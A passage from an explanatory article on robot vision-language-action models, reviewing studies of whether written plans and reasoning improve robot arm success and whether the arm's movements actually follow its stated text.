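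The models that didn't write out a plan kept between 37% and 70% of the gain. The real arm made only 111 attempts per model, so the gap between 77.5% success with the text and 69.4% without it could be chance, but the gap between 77.5% and 60.4% probably isn't. Without the text, the arm picked up wrong objects or hit obstacles. When it had to reach for ketchup, a wrench or a mallet, it succeeded two-thirds of the time with the text and at most 22% of the time without it, though there were few such trials.

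Leaving out the written plan also makes the arm much faster. On the same graphics card, a model that wrote a plan produced 0.3 to 0.5 actions a second, compared with 3 to 4 for a model that didn't. A more powerful chip and optimised software raised the plan-writing model's rate to between 1 and 1.2 actions a second.

Foutter and colleagues call reasoning "functional" if it improves a model's performance, whether or not it is faithful. Reasoning was functional for Chen's faster models, but those models don't write out their reasoning, so there is no text to check for faithfulness.

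Researchers at Xiaomi Robotics and several universities drew a similar conclusion in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), which describes a collection of 978,743 recorded robot attempts with written reasoning. In smaller tests of each kind of text, adding only the goal, the plan or the sub-task slightly lowered the success rate from a base of 19%. Adding the next movement raised it by 4.1 percentage points, and adding every kind of text raised it by 8.2.

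The resulting model, ERVLA, learns from reasoning but normally acts without it. It succeeded 86.9% of the time on a simulated test with altered lighting, camera positions and layouts, compared with 70.8% for a version trained without reasoning. During training, the model also proposes several candidate movements and scores them. Removing this step but keeping the reasoning lowered performance even more, to 61.9%.

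On real arms, ERVLA succeeded in 55% of trials, π0.5 (a model from Physical Intelligence) in 53%, and Zawalski's original method in 24%, although the three differ in much besides their reasoning. The Xiaomi paper concludes that developers should treat written reasoning as a training signal, not merely as something the robot writes while it works.

An engineer can still switch ERVLA's text on to investigate a fault. But the model may behave differently when it writes, so the text might not explain a failure that happened with the text off.

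### Whether the arm does what it wrote

A robot can write a correct plan and still fail to carry it out. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, found that every plan their model wrote for familiar simulated tasks was correct. Most failures came from the arm's movements. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese.

The method checks the arm's movements against the plan before the arm moves. The model generates up to ten possible sequences of movements, a simulator predicts how each would end, and GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the plan. The arm carries out the first sequence that passes this check. The success rate was 94% to 97% on familiar tasks, and on new combinations of those tasks the method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods.

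This check lets the plan influence the movement, because GPT-4o would accept a different sequence if the plan were different. But the predictions were unusually accurate because they came from copies of the simulator in which the arm then moved. A robot in a kitchen would need a model of that kitchen to make such predictions.

Without such a check, the text can have little relation to the movement. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, studied DeepThinkVLA, which writes new text before every ten steps of a simulated arm. When the text included an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved that way in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and moved no more than 2 millimetres in the other 76.1%. Some of the cases with little or no movement may be harmless, since the text can include an intention to grasp a bowl while the arm is still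 on its way there, but this is less likely to explain the movements in the opposite direction.

The researchers then trained a second model to detect likely errors as the text appeared and steer it towards correct wording. According to an AI judge, the share of correct statements about what the gripper was holding rose from 69.3% to 90.2%. The task success rate stayed at about 78% over 1,509 attempts. In a further test, they replaced all the text and ran the same 100 attempts each time.

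| Text given to the arm | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Correct text | 89% |
| Stated action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the test could have missed an effect of up to about 10 points. But the arm would have failed far more often if it had consistently carried out the reversed actions. The replacements changed the gripper's commands in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases, though not in the direction the new text described. The driving model ORION responded to its text in a similar way.

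The same steering method worked better on Alpamayo 1.5. In 300 difficult simulated scenes, correcting the model's text reduced the number of scenes with a collision from 46 to 32. Over all 888 scenes, the collision rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be due to chance.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found that text had a much stronger effect on DeepThinkVLA. They used ten tasks set in the same scene, so the camera image didn't reveal which one the arm should do. Changing the object in the instruction, for example from "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box", cut success by 85.8 points. When they kept the wrong instruction but inserted the text the model would have written for the right one, success recovered by 47.8 points.

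The two results are compatible if the text matters mainly where the scene leaves the goal open. In the shared scene, wrong object names in the text reduced performance by 20.8 points even when the instruction was correct. The harm was concentrated in that set of tasks, one of four from which Karnik and colleagues drew their 1,509 attempts. In the other three, the scene shows more of the goal.

Training can make a model's movements and text match more closely. Foutter's critic does this for driving, and Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) did it for robot arms in *From Reasoning to Action*. Their model's text consists mostly of numbers for how far to move and turn, whether to close the gripper, and where the gripper should end up in the image. For each text, the model proposes eight movements. Training favours those that match the numbers and whose predicted result puts the gripper in the right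 place.

The gripper's agreement with the text rose from 69.8% to 91.8%. The success rate rose much less, from 47.5% to 51.8% on one simulated benchmark and from 73.5% to 75.5% on another. Each benchmark had about 500 attempts, so both gains could be due to chance.

### Using an account of the failure to try again

Closer agreement between the text and the arm's movement seems to help more when the text comes from a better source. In two difficult simulated tasks, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol correct the stated movement when the robot's model got it wrong.

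| Task and model | Success without correction | Success with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a flower, original model | 24% | 52% |
| Inserting a flower, trained to follow its text | 26% | 66% |
| Handling a chemistry tube, original model | 22% | 40% |
| Handling a chemistry tube, trained to follow its text | 30% | 52% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the arm's own 1.3-billion-parameter language model. The gain therefore shows that the arm benefits from good directions it can follow, rather than from its own reasoning. The corrections also specified only the next movement, not why the last one had failed.

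An earlier system, described in *REFLECT* (2023), does explain the robot's failures. It condenses the robot's images, sounds and other records into a summary, then questions a language model about the summary in stages until it has a likely cause. A planning program uses that cause to write a new plan. For example, if the explanation is that an arm failed to put a bowl in a cupboard because the door was shut, the new plan can begin by opening the door. The system did better than several alternatives, including versions of itself with parts removed, on failures from simulated and real robots.

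*I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) describes a successor, RONAR, which picks out key events and narrates them as the robot works. One test measures how often the explanation of a failure matches the true cause. The comparison with REFLECT was uneven because the robot had no microphone, so REFLECT had to work without sound.

In the experiments by Das and colleagues, a person had to understand the explanation and choose the fix. Here a program uses the explanation to choose the fix, so nobody has to be convinced, and the arm's next attempt roughly tests whether the explanation was right. If the arm opens the cupboard and still can't put the bowl in, the closed door was at most part of the problem.

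A successful retry is weaker evidence, because the arm might have succeeded without an explanation. An arm that succeeds in 24% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in two attempts 42% of the time. A fair test would give every robot a second attempt and vary only whether the planning program receives the true cause of the failure, a plausible false cause, or nothing. In tabletop experiments, researchers could recreate the same failure for each version.
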